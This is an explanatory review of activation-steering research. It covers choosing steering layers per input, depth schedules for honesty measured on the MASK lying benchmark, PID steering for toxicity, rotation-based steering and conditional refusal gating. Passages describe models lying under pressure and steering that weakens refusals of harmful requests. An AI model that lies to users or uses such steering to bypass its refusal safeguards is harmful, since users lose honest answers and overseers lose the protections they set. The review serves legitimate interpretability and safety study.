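Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, give up the fixed layer and choose one for each input. They need a score for how well steering works on a single input, and they use steerability. For a desired answer $y_+$ and an undesired answer $y_-$, the model's preference at strength $\alpha$ is

$$m(\alpha)=\log p_\alpha(y_+)-\log p_\alpha(y_-).$$

They measure $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line. Since the strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope is

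$$s=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{\alpha}\alpha\, m(\alpha).$$

A steerability of $s = 1.26$ means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about $e^{1.26}\approx 3.5$. If $s$ is negative, adding the vector makes the desired answer less likely. Gadgil and colleagues call an input steerable if $s$ is positive.

The slope doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers one answer before steering. If the unsteered model prefers the undesired answer by 100 to 1 and the steerability is 1.26, the largest strength multiplies the odds of the desired answer by less than 7. The model still prefers the undesired answer, even though the input counts as steerable. The slope can also be steep on an input where the model already gives the desired answer almost every time.

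### A four-token model with two best layers

Gadgil and colleagues prove with a tiny model that the best layer can depend on the input. The model has four tokens and a state of two numbers. Layer 1 looks up the state for a token, layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero, and a final step turns the result into a score for each token. The desired behaviour increases with the first number. For the second number, values between 0 and 16 are worse than either 0 or 16, and values above 16 are better.

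The usual averaging recipe gives the vector (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. Two of the tokens start with a negative second number. If the operator steers them at layer 1, that number becomes more negative, layer 2 resets it to zero, and only the gain in the first number remains. If the operator steers them at layer 2, the vector is added after the reset, so the second number moves from 0 to 4, into the dip. The other two tokens start with a second number of 16. Steering them at layer 1 lowers it to 10, inside the dip, and steering them at layer 2 raises it to 20, beyond the dip.

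So layer 1 is best for two tokens and layer 2 for the other two, and for all four, steering at the wrong layer is worse than not steering. This result depends on the dip, because layer 2 would always be best if the behaviour were a linear function of the token scores. The proof establishes that the best layer can vary, but measurements on real models are needed to find out how much it does.

### How far the best layer moves

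Gadgil and colleagues made those measurements with 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Eight sets concern personality and beliefs, such as narcissism or openness, and have the options Yes and No. Five sets concern risks from advanced AI, such as whether the model would accept a change to its goals, and some of their options are full sentences. The main models were Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, which has 40 layers. The fixed layer in each comparison was the one with the highest average steerability for the behaviour being tested, usually layer 11 or 13 in Llama and layer 21 or 31 in Qwen.

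With contrastive vectors, the best layer for an individual input was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. An oracle that picks the best layer for each input would raise steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Some gain was certain, because an oracle can never do worse than a fixed layer. The question is how much of that gain a rule could achieve using only the prompt.

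The comparison also uses the same steering strengths at every layer, which can favour certain layers for every input. This bias is less likely to explain why two questions about the same trait have different best layers.

### Predicting the layer from the prompt

The predictor works as follows:

1. For each training question, Gadgil and colleagues measure steerability at every layer and record the best layer as the label. They drop layers that are never best, which leaves about 24 of 32 in Llama and 35 of 40 in Qwen.
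2. An embedding model from OpenAI turns the question into a vector of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A small neural network learns to predict the label from this vector. Each behaviour has its own network, trained on 40% of the questions, with 10% for validation and 50% for testing.
4. For a new prompt, the software computes the embedding, predicts a layer, and adds that layer's steering vector at the last token.

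The sweep in step 1 takes about 7 hours per behaviour for Llama and 11 for Qwen, but finding a good fixed layer requires the same sweep. Training the network for contrastive vectors takes less than a second. At run time, the extra steps add 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per example.

The table also covers Learn to Steer, an earlier method in which a small network produces a separate steering vector for each input.

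| Model and vectors | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Steerable inputs, fixed | Steerable inputs, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, contrastive | 1.259 | 1.502 | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, Learn to Steer | 2.098 | 2.363 | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, contrastive | 1.493 | 1.675 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, Learn to Steer | 1.888 | 2.071 | 87.5% | 91.8% |

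With contrastive vectors, the predictor raised steerability by 19% on Llama and 12% on Qwen, compared with 55% and 86% for the oracle. That would be roughly a third of the possible gain on Llama and a seventh on Qwen, though the averages may not be comparable. For example, if the oracle's figures are averages of percentage gains, a few behaviours with very low steerability at the fixed layer could inflate them.

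The choice of vector mattered more than the choice of layer. Switching from contrastive vectors to Learn to Steer at a fixed layer raised steerability by 67% on Llama and 26% on Qwen. Predicting the layer then added another 13% on Llama and 10% on Qwen, so the two improvements are partly additive.

Gadgil and colleagues describe their predictors' accuracy as moderate. On the two open-ended tasks below, the predictors were right about the best layer for only about 40% to 45% of inputs. A near miss often does little harm, because the second- and third-best layers for an input also beat the fixed layer on average. To make the labels easier to learn, the researchers therefore labeled each question with whichever of its three best layers was most often best across the whole dataset. Steerability with contrastive vectors rose slightly further, to 1.538 on Llama and 1.745 on Qwen.

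### Changed prompts

Gadgil and colleagues tested whether the predictor would fail on a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on. Without retraining it, they added a sentence stating that the model does or does not have the trait, either in the system message or before the question. With contrastive vectors, steerability changed as follows.

| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B, fixed → predicted | Qwen 1.5 14B, fixed → predicted |
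|---|---|---|
| System message, has the trait | 1.422 → 1.821 | 1.427 → 1.685 |
| System message, lacks the trait | 1.503 → 1.902 | 1.143 → 1.472 |
| Before the question, has the trait | 1.140 → 1.674 | 1.295 → 1.454 |
| Before the question, lacks the trait | 1.028 → 1.172 | 0.939 → 1.154 |

The predictor kept its advantage in all eight cases, and in most of them the relative gain was larger than on the original prompts. In a few cases the fixed layer had negative average steerability. This happened in Qwen for narcissism, when the system message stated the trait, and for openness, when text before the question stated its absence. Choosing the layer for each input made the average positive again.

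These changes are mild, since the questions stay the same and the added sentence follows a template. They show that the predictor still works when the prompt contains a new sentence, but not that it would work on the variety of requests in ordinary use.

### Open-ended answers

Gadgil and colleagues also used two tasks without answer options: truthfulness, with 817 questions about common misconceptions, and safety, with 1,000 requests that each have a safer and a less safe response. They computed steerability from the total log-probability of the desired and undesired reference answers. This shows which reference answer the model assigns a higher probability, but it is only indirect evidence of what the model would write.

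In Llama, contrastive steering for safety at a fixed layer had no useful effect on average, with a mean steerability of −0.045. Predicting the layer raised the mean to 0.857, but the share of steerable inputs rose only from 47.7% to 55.9%. With Learn to Steer, the mean rose from −0.059 to 0.328, but only 47.3% of inputs were steerable, so the positive mean came from large gains on a minority of requests. In Qwen, where safety steering already worked, predicting the layer raised steerability from 5.044 to 5.982 with contrastive vectors.

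For truthfulness, the reported averages with contrastive vectors are identical for Llama and Qwen, 0.715 with a fixed layer and 0.830 with a predicted one. This is probably a copying error, because Qwen's fixed-layer results under changed prompts are between 1.09 and 1.39. With Learn to Steer, predicting the layer raised Llama's steerability from 0.886 to 3.175, although the share of steerable inputs increased by only two percentage points. For Qwen, the predicted layer did slightly worse than the fixed one (2.575 against 2.722), but the difference is within the margin of error.

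GPT-5.5 rated the generated answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, repetition and coherence. At strength 1, every average was above 4.5, with no substantial difference between steered and unsteered answers. The researchers did not report whether the same answers were more truthful or safer, so it is unclear how much steering changed behaviour while text quality stayed this high. They also did not test knowledge or reasoning under steering.

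### Two or three layers, and a larger model

The predictor ranks all the layers, so an operator can also steer at the top two or three. Gadgil and colleagues added the vectors from the lowest chosen layer upwards, so each later vector was added to a state that the earlier ones had already changed. Steerability results on the multiple-choice questions were mixed.

| Model and vectors | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
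|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, contrastive | 1.502 | 1.746 | 1.611 |
| Llama 2 7B, Learn to Steer | 2.363 | 1.192 | 1.062 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, contrastive | 1.675 | 2.094 | 2.061 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, Learn to Steer | 2.071 | 1.146 | 1.029 |

Steering at a second layer helped contrastive steering but cut the steerability of Learn to Steer roughly in half. Learn to Steer already fits its vector to the input, so steering at full strength a second time may overshoot. On the open-ended tasks, more layers usually helped both methods, except for contrastive steering for safety in Llama. Each extra layer was also steered at full strength, so these results do not separate the benefit of more layers from that of more steering. Separating them requires keeping the total steering strength fixed and dividing it among the layers.

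In Qwen3 32B, a newer model with 64 layers, the predictor raised contrastive steerability on the multiple-choice questions from 0.229 to 0.985, and the share of steerable inputs from 52% to 78%. The gain was this large in large part because steering at the fixed layer had worked poorly. With Learn to Steer, the predictor raised steerability from 0.873 to 0.982.

### Better layers or a guess at the answer

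Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, trained a similar predictor on Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. They used yes-or-no questions about six traits. For Llama, their unsteered and LayerNavigator averages match those of Nguyen and colleagues to within 0.1 points, so the two sets of results can be compared. The table gives the average probability of the answer that fits the trait, with contrastive steering at one layer.

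| Choice of layer in Llama 3 8B | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.6% | both |
| Random layer | 80.0% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| TopoSteer | 83.4% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Best fixed layer for each trait, chosen with the test answers | 85.3% | Nelwan and Wicaksono |
| Predicted layer for each input | 87.0% | Nelwan and Wicaksono |
| Best layer for each input, chosen with the test answers | 87.5% | Nelwan and Wicaksono |

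A good fixed layer adds 7.7 points, and choosing the best layer for each input would add only 2.2 more. In Aya, the predicted layer scored 88.6% and the best fixed layer 88.7%. These gains look much smaller than the oracle's 55% and 86% partly because of how they are measured. Without steering, Llama already gave the desired answer a probability of at least 99% on 42% of the inputs, and Aya did so on 80%. On such inputs, steerability can rise a lot while the probability barely changes.

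Nelwan and Wicaksono also asked what the predictor had learned. The desired answer is Yes for some questions about a trait and No for others. In Llama, steering at fixed layers that raised the probability of the desired answer when it was Yes could lower that probability when the desired answer was No. A predictor could therefore do well by inferring the desired answer from the question and choosing a layer where steering makes that word more likely.

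To test this, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the desired answer was Yes or No, and prepared one fixed set of three layers for each case. The predictor that ranked layers for every input beat these two sets in only 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and none of 12 on Aya. However, finding the two sets took 155 times as many steered runs as producing the predictor's training data. With equal numbers of runs, the fixed sets still won all 12 comparisons on Aya but lost 8 of 12 on Llama. Some of the predictor's advantage on Llama may therefore come from a finer choice of layer, but guessing the answer accounts for much of the benefit.

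Gadgil and colleagues' predictor could have used the same shortcut, because most of their datasets have Yes and No as the options. Nelwan and Wicaksono did not rerun that predictor, so we don't know how much it relied on the shortcut. They also found that a model can choose the answer that fits a trait and then explain that it holds no such belief, so any score based on answer options is a weak measure of the trait.

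The open-ended tasks have no Yes or No answer to guess, so the gains there are better evidence that the best layer depends on the content of the request. But those gains are uneven, and each predictor served only one behaviour. An operator who wanted a model to be both safer and more truthful would need two predictors, which might choose different layers for the same request. Gadgil and colleagues did not test such combinations. Their predictor also always picks a layer, even for inputs that no layer steers the right way. A prompt-level gate could skip steering for those inputs.

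## Spreading the strength over many layers

When Gadgil and colleagues steered at a second or third layer, they used full strength each time, so the total push grew with the number of layers. In one comparison in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) kept the total fixed and changed only how they divided it among the layers. Their goal was to get language models to report their beliefs even when a prompt pressures them to lie. A smooth schedule that peaks partway up the model did better than three other ways of dividing the same total, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

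### A bell-shaped schedule

Góral and colleagues recorded the state at the last token of paired honest and dishonest prompts and subtracted one from the other. Instead of averaging the differences, they took the main direction along which the differences vary (the first principal component) as the steering vector $d_l$ for layer $l$. They then added it at every layer with the strength

$$\alpha_l = \exp\left(-\frac{(l-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

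where $\mu$ is the layer at the centre of the schedule and $\sigma$ sets its width. This is a depth schedule with no gate, so every input receives the same push. For a model with 32 layers, a centre of 16 and a width of 4 would give these strengths:

| Layer | Strength | Sum of strengths up to this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 1.91 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 5.51 |
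| 20 | 0.61 | 8.73 |
| 24 | 0.14 | 9.86 |
| 28 | 0.01 | 10.02 |

Each push stays in the residual stream, so if the steering vectors pointed the same way in every layer, the last column would show the total push at each depth. This total rises slowly at first, fastest around layer 16, and hardly at all after layer 24, whereas single-layer steering adds the whole push at one layer.

Because the norm of the state grows from layer to layer, the strength relative to the norm peaks at a slightly lower layer than the strength itself. If the norm grew by 5% per layer, the relative strength would follow a bell curve of the same width, with its peak 0.8 layers lower. With a width of 8, the peak would be about 3 layers lower.

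The formula as written also fixes the peak at 1, although the paper's introduction mentions an adjustable amplitude. With the peak fixed, the strengths add up to about $2.5\sigma$, so widening the schedule also increases the total strength.

### How MASK measures honesty

Góral and colleagues scored the models on MASK, a benchmark that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that repeats a false belief is inaccurate but honest, and a model that contradicts its own belief is lying. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition that one can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

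1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement. Some prompts lead it to lie to the user, and others ask for text that could mislead a wider audience, such as a press statement.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second language model works out what the statement and the belief each imply about the proposition, and a program compares the two. A mismatch counts as a lie.

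Ren and colleagues do not count a response as a lie if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. Their honesty score is one minus the share of lies. On 150 examples they labelled by hand, the automatic result matched their label 86.4% of the time.

By this score, a steering vector could make a model look more honest just by making it evasive. Góral and colleagues do not say how they treated evasive answers, but they probably counted only statements that matched the model's belief, in which case evasion would not have helped. Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.8 without steering. If the score were one minus the share of lies, the model would have lied on 79% of examples, compared with 63% for Grok 2, the worst of the ten models that Ren and colleagues list.

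### Results on seven models

With the bell-shaped schedule, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 20.8 to 38.0. The results of single-layer steering varied considerably across three other models.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Bell-shaped schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

On both Qwen models, single-layer steering made honesty worse, while the schedule improved it by about 7 points. On Mistral, single-layer steering beat the schedule by almost 8 points. The abstract and ICLR listing of *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* report that the schedule beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models, but the paper's conclusion reports that it beat single-layer steering in five. Mistral is one exception, and the text does not name a second.

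The losses on Qwen are odd, because Góral and colleagues had searched for the best layer and strength on a quarter of MASK. Either no setting in their search helped, or the best one helped on that quarter but not on the rest. They tuned the centre and width of the schedule on the same quarter and scored every method on the whole benchmark, including the examples used for tuning. Some of the reported gain may come from fitting those examples.

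In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) report a significant rise in scores on the same benchmark, MASK, from steering at a single layer along one honesty direction. Their methods push only the tokens whose states fall below a threshold. In their honesty tests on Llama 3.3 70B, steering worked best at around layer 26 of 80. They used different models and chose tokens differently from Góral and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable, but the findings still weaken the case that single-layer steering is inherently brittle.

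Herbster and colleagues also chose only settings that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level, and they tested general capability. Góral and colleagues report neither fluency nor capability, so a reader cannot tell whether either got worse with the 17-point gain on Llama.

Góral and colleagues also did not compare their schedule with a written instruction. Ren and colleagues had found that a system prompt asking for honesty added 12.2 points on Llama 2 7B and 8.8 on the 13B version. Training a small set of extra weights to move the model's state towards honesty added 6.6 points on the 7B version and 13.1 on the 13B. Góral and colleagues' schedule scored higher than this kind of training on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

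### Dividing the same total in different ways

The equal-budget comparison used those same two models. Góral and colleagues held the total strength fixed and tried three other allocations:

- **Random:** they distributed the total over the layers at random.
- **Uniform:** every layer received the same share.
- **Box-shaped:** a band of neighbouring layers around the best single layer shared the total equally, and the other layers received nothing.

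The bell-shaped schedule produced the highest honesty on both models. Since the schedules had the same total strength, the differences must come from how that strength was distributed across layers.

The comparison does not show that the smooth shape itself helps. The box was centred on the best single layer, which was layer 10 in Llama, while Góral and colleagues searched separately for the bell curve's centre, so the two may have differed in position as well as shape. The search also gave the bell curve two tuned settings, while the uniform and random allocations had none. Uniform steering also pushes early layers harder relative to their smaller states, so its poor result might only confirm that early layers are a bad place to steer. Mistral, where concentrating the push worked best, was not part of this test.

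The measure of the total also matters, and the paper variously calls it strength, energy and norm. In the example with 32 layers, the bell curve's strengths add up to 10.0 and their squares to 7.1. A uniform schedule with the same sum would use a strength of 0.31 in every layer. One with the same sum of squares would use 0.47, which makes the sum of its strengths 50% larger.

### When spreading should help

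Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, calculate the best allocation for a given prompt instead of assuming a shape. They approximate the layers above each push by a linear model with 32 dimensions. Let $g_l$ be the gain of layer $l$, meaning the change in a score at the top of the model for each unit of push at that layer. The total change is then roughly

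$$\Delta y \approx \sum_l g_l\,\alpha_l,$$

and the schedule that reaches a target $\Delta y$ with the smallest sum of squared strengths is

$$\alpha_l^* = \frac{\Delta y}{\sum_k g_k^2}\; g_l.$$

Each layer should receive strength in proportion to its gain, so a bell curve centred on the middle layers is best only if the gains have that shape. In GPT-2-large, an older model, the gains often had a different shape. For some tasks they kept rising towards the last layers, and for others they were about equally high across a broad band of middle and late layers. The linear model's ranking of the layers almost exactly matched the ranking from direct measurements, with rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00.

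Nettasinghe and Joseph then applied the calculated schedule to the full model. The schedule always needed the least energy (the sum of squared strengths) or tied for the least. Uniform steering was the best of the simple rules but usually needed about two to five times as much energy as the schedule, and steering only the last layer often needed ten times as much.

The choice to measure the budget by squared strengths itself favours spreading. If ten layers have the same gain, dividing a push equally among them produces the same effect as applying it all at one layer, with a tenth of the sum of squares. If the budget were the plain sum of strengths, spreading could never do better in this linear model than putting all the strength into the layer with the highest gain.

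The right measure of total strength is the one that tracks damage to the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* found that the loss from a small push grows with the square of its strength, which supports adding the squares of the layers' strengths if each push causes damage separately. But the pushes accumulate in the residual stream. If they point the same way, the top layer receives their full sum however the strength is divided, and spreading it would not reduce the damage there. Neither study of allocation measured fluency, so neither shows which case is closer to the truth.

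Other results from 2026 also suggest that steering more layers does not always help. *First-Order Steering* (2026) compared steering one layer with steering all layers for three writing habits, including the use of analogies and bullet points, and found that the benefit of steering all layers depended on the model. In *Steering by Influence* (2026), the examples' influence on the concept was concentrated in the middle layers, but the method used the same strength across layers. The paper leaves stronger steering of the middle layers to future work.

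### Setting the strength from accumulated error

A schedule can also take account of how much earlier layers have already achieved. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a rule from industrial control, where a controller repeatedly measures the distance from a target and corrects for it. The error $r_l$ at layer $l$ is the mean state on examples of the wanted behaviour minus the mean state on the other examples. In the version for reducing toxicity, they work upwards through the layers and steer the unwanted examples at each layer before measuring the error at the next. With three constants $a$, $b$ and $c$, the push at layer $l$ is

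$$v_l = a\,r_l + b\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{l-1}) + c\,(r_l - r_{l-1}).$$

The three terms give the method its name, PID Steering, for proportional, integral and derivative:

- The proportional term responds to the current error.
- The integral term adds up the errors of all earlier layers, so a gap that persists leads to a stronger and stronger push.
- The derivative term weakens the push when the error is already shrinking, which limits overshooting.

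Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error along one direction is 4, 3 and 2.5 in three successive layers, and the proportional, integral and derivative constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The push at the third layer is $2.5 + 0.1 \times 7 - 0.05 \times 0.5 \approx 3.2$, compared with 2.5 from the proportional term alone.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues show that ordinary steering with mean differences corresponds to the proportional term alone. In their analysis, this term leaves a lasting error if the layers keep disturbing the state, and the integral term removes the part of that error that steering can affect.

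PID Steering computes its vectors before anyone uses the model, from averages over training examples. The vectors are the same for every input, so the method is a schedule rather than a gate, unlike feedback along the token sequence, which reacts to the text as the model writes it. In PID Steering, adding errors from earlier layers can change the direction of the push as well as its strength.

The table shows toxicity results, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text. The layer-by-layer method also measures each error after steering the layers below, but uses only the proportional term.

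| Model | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | No steering | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| | Contrastive steering | 1.20% | 14.60 | 51.7% |
| | Layer by layer | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8% |
| | PID Steering | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | No steering | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| | Contrastive steering | 1.82% | 9.40 | 64.3% |
| | Layer by layer | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2% |
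| | PID Steering | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

PID Steering had the lowest toxicity on both models. On Gemma, it also had the highest perplexity and the lowest MMLU score of all the methods tested, so its reduction in toxicity over the layer-by-layer method (0.17 points, with a spread of about 0.2 between runs) may only reflect stronger steering. The Llama result is better evidence, because toxicity was lower than with the layer-by-layer method while the MMLU score and perplexity on Wikipedia were slightly better. However, perplexity on the model's own text rose from 5.71 to 6.08. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues set the three constants one at a time and acknowledge that they may have missed better combinations.

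### Leaving out layers that do not separate the classes

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) steer only some layers. At each layer, they compute the mean state for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, then project both means onto one direction shared by all layers. They steer the layer only if the two projections have opposite signs. In Qwen2.5 7B, both projections were close to zero in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers, and drew closer together again near the output.

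The rule is stricter than a test of separation. Mean projections of 3 and −2 pass, but 5 and 1 fail, even though they are almost as far apart. The stricter rule makes sense for Dang and Ngo's method, which rotates the part of the state that lies in a chosen plane by a set angle, leaving the state's length unchanged. If the method added a vector instead, there would be less reason to require the two means to fall on opposite sides of zero.

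To test coherence, Dang and Ngo tried 36 angles around the full circle on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. With Selective Steering, perplexity never exceeded their limit of 2.0, while two earlier rotation methods often exceeded it, especially in small models. Selective Steering also ranked first or second on every model in a check for repetitive text, based on how far the text could be compressed.

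They then measured capability at the angle where each method had changed refusals most. Each figure is the percentage of 100 questions answered correctly. The adaptive method is the stronger of the two earlier rotation methods.

| Model | Test | No steering | Selective Steering | Adaptive rotation | Activation Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 85 | 88 | 88 | 64 |
| | MMLU | 66 | 66 | 67 | 51 |
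| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 43 | 46 | 35 | 12 |
| | MMLU | 46 | 42 | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GSM8K | 88 | 88 | 85 | 0 |
| | MMLU | 61 | 61 | 52 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 70 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| | MMLU | 54 | 54 | 13 | 0 |

Selective Steering kept nearly all of the models' capability, and its advantage was largest on Gemma 2 2B. Activation Addition's scores of zero probably make adding a vector look worse than it is. A model that answers nothing correctly has been steered far too strongly, and a fair comparison would have lowered the strength until the text was coherent again.

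The refusal tests measured how far steering could weaken refusals of harmful requests. On the main classifier, Selective Steering matched or beat the earlier methods on all eight models. The main results do not cover strengthening refusals, which is the more useful case. Dang and Ngo report that removing either the layer rule or the length-preserving rotation made the results much worse, so an operator who used only the layer rule could not count on the same results.

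### Controlling strength by the number of layers

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, use the number of steered layers to control how hard they push. Their method, DIRECTER, adds no steering vector. It multiplies the attention keys of the instruction in the prompt by 100, so that the model pays more attention to it. After reading the prompt, the software ranks the layers by how much scaling each one disturbs attention throughout the model. For each new token, it then follows these steps:

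1. It computes the next-token probabilities without steering.
2. It steers all the layers and finds the token that is now most likely.
3. It accepts the steered result if that token had at least half the probability of the top token in step 1.
4. Otherwise, it drops the less influential half of the layers and tries again. If no set of layers passes, it uses the unsteered probabilities.

For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.4 without steering, the token chosen with steering must also have an unsteered probability of at least 0.2. If the second most likely token is below that threshold, the software skips steering because no other token could qualify.

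Kang and Kim vary the number of layers because the multiplier is a poor way to control strength. Performance was stable for multipliers from 10 to 100,000, and raising the multiplier above about 100 changed few additional tokens. This is probably because multiplying a key by 100 also multiplies its match with the query by 100 before the exponential, so an instruction token with a clear positive match already takes almost all the attention and a larger multiplier can add little.

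On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.5% without steering and 81.8% with DIRECTER. Steering a fixed number of layers throughout the response helped slightly when the number was small and hurt badly when it was large. On mathematics problems with a required answer format, DIRECTER raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 79.2% to 99.1% and the share of correct answers from 82.7% to 86.9%. PASTA, an earlier method that steers attention with a constant setting, formatted almost as many answers correctly, but only 62.7% of its answers were correct.

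Text quality was almost unchanged (4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.39), and the model generated text about 16% more slowly. These results concern attention to a written instruction, and the number of layers may affect a steering vector added to the residual stream differently.

Most of the benefit seems to come from adjusting the push at each token, and a smaller part from knowing which layers to keep. In an ablation that replaced Kang and Kim's ranking of the layers with a random order, accuracy on IFEval was still 80.2%, so random layers kept more than half of the improvement over no steering. Reversing the ranking gave 79.0%.

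## A switch set by the prompt: conditional refusal

A depth schedule steers harmless requests as strongly as harmful ones. The idea of using the prompt to determine whether to steer comes from Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024 to limit refusals to chosen categories of requests.

### The refusal vector and the condition vector

CAST uses two vectors per layer. The first is an ordinary steering vector, which Lee and colleagues call the behaviour vector. For refusal, they took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and combined each with 100 pairs of opening words, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". This gave 10,000 pairs in which only the start of the reply differs. They averaged the model's state over the opening words, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component.

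The second is the condition vector, which represents a category of prompts. To build one for harm, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 90 harmful prompts for each of the 45 categories in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests a model should refuse, for a total of 4,050. They paired each prompt with a random Alpaca instruction and used the same method, except that they averaged the state over the whole prompt.

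To check a prompt, the software projects the state $h$ onto the condition vector $c$ and computes the cosine similarity between the state and its projection:

$$s = \operatorname{sim}(h, \operatorname{proj}_c h), \qquad \operatorname{proj}_c h = \frac{c\cdot h}{c\cdot c}\,c.$$

Multiplying this out gives

$$s = \frac{|c\cdot h|}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $c$ without its sign. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply the tanh function to the projection, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged.) A high similarity does not always indicate harm. The recipe subtracts the mean state when it builds $c$, but the check uses the full state, so harmful prompts can have higher or lower similarities than harmless ones. The gate therefore opens above a threshold $\tau$ in some models and below it in others.

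A grid search finds the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. The software runs each training prompt once and records its similarity at every layer in the first half of the model. It then tries all combinations of the three settings and keeps the one with the highest

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts that open the gate, $FP$ the number of harmless prompts that open it, and $FN$ the number of harmful prompts that do not. Trying another combination requires no further runs of the model, and most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat. Thresholds do not transfer between models: useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 in Zephyr, another small chat model. Lee and colleagues chose the layers and strength of the refusal vector by hand.

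### One harmful and one harmless prompt

Hermes 2 Pro is a version of Llama 3 8B that answers most harmful requests. For this model, the search chose layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. A similarity of 0.048 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees, so the gate depends on small differences in angle between states that are all nearly perpendicular to the condition vector.

Two of Lee and colleagues' example prompts, with invented similarities, show what happens next:

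1. During prefill, the software computes the similarity at layer 7. It gets 0.03 for "Make fun of my Muslim classmate" and 0.06 for "Give me a list of world religions".
2. The first value is below 0.048, so the gate opens. The second is above it, so the gate stays closed.
3. For the harmful prompt, the software adds the refusal vector at layers 15 and 17 to 24, with a strength of 1.7, in every later forward pass. Each token of the response receives the push.
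4. For the harmless prompt, the software adds nothing, and the response is the same as without CAST.

The software does not repeat the check during decoding. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplemented CAST, also checks only during prefill, to save computation. This adds almost no computation, but a mistake in the check affects the entire response.

### Refusals with and without the gate

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table gives the percentage of each set that each model refused.

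| Model | No steering, harmful | No steering, harmless | Constant steering, harmful | Constant steering, harmless | CAST, harmful | CAST, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 0.6 | 77.1 | 46.0 | 69.8 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 5.2 | 93.3 | 89.6 | 86.2 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 0.2 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 88.2 | 6.8 |
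| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 91.8 | 83.3 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 2.4 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 83.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 3.0 | 84.4 | 80.6 | 86.7 | 3.2 |

Constant steering made most of the models refuse nearly everything. With CAST, refusals of harmless prompts stayed within 7 percentage points of the unsteered rate. On the first six models, CAST kept between 76% and 83% of the extra refusals of harmful prompts that constant steering produced, so the gate probably missed about a fifth of the harmful prompts where it was needed. For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained to refuse, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

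The absolute rates are uncertain because of how Lee and colleagues counted refusals. They counted a response if a classifier labelled it a refusal or if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "sorry", "harm", "violence" and "illegal". A response that fulfilled a request for a violent story could therefore count as a refusal. This inflates the unsteered rates too, so the increases are more reliable than the absolute rates.

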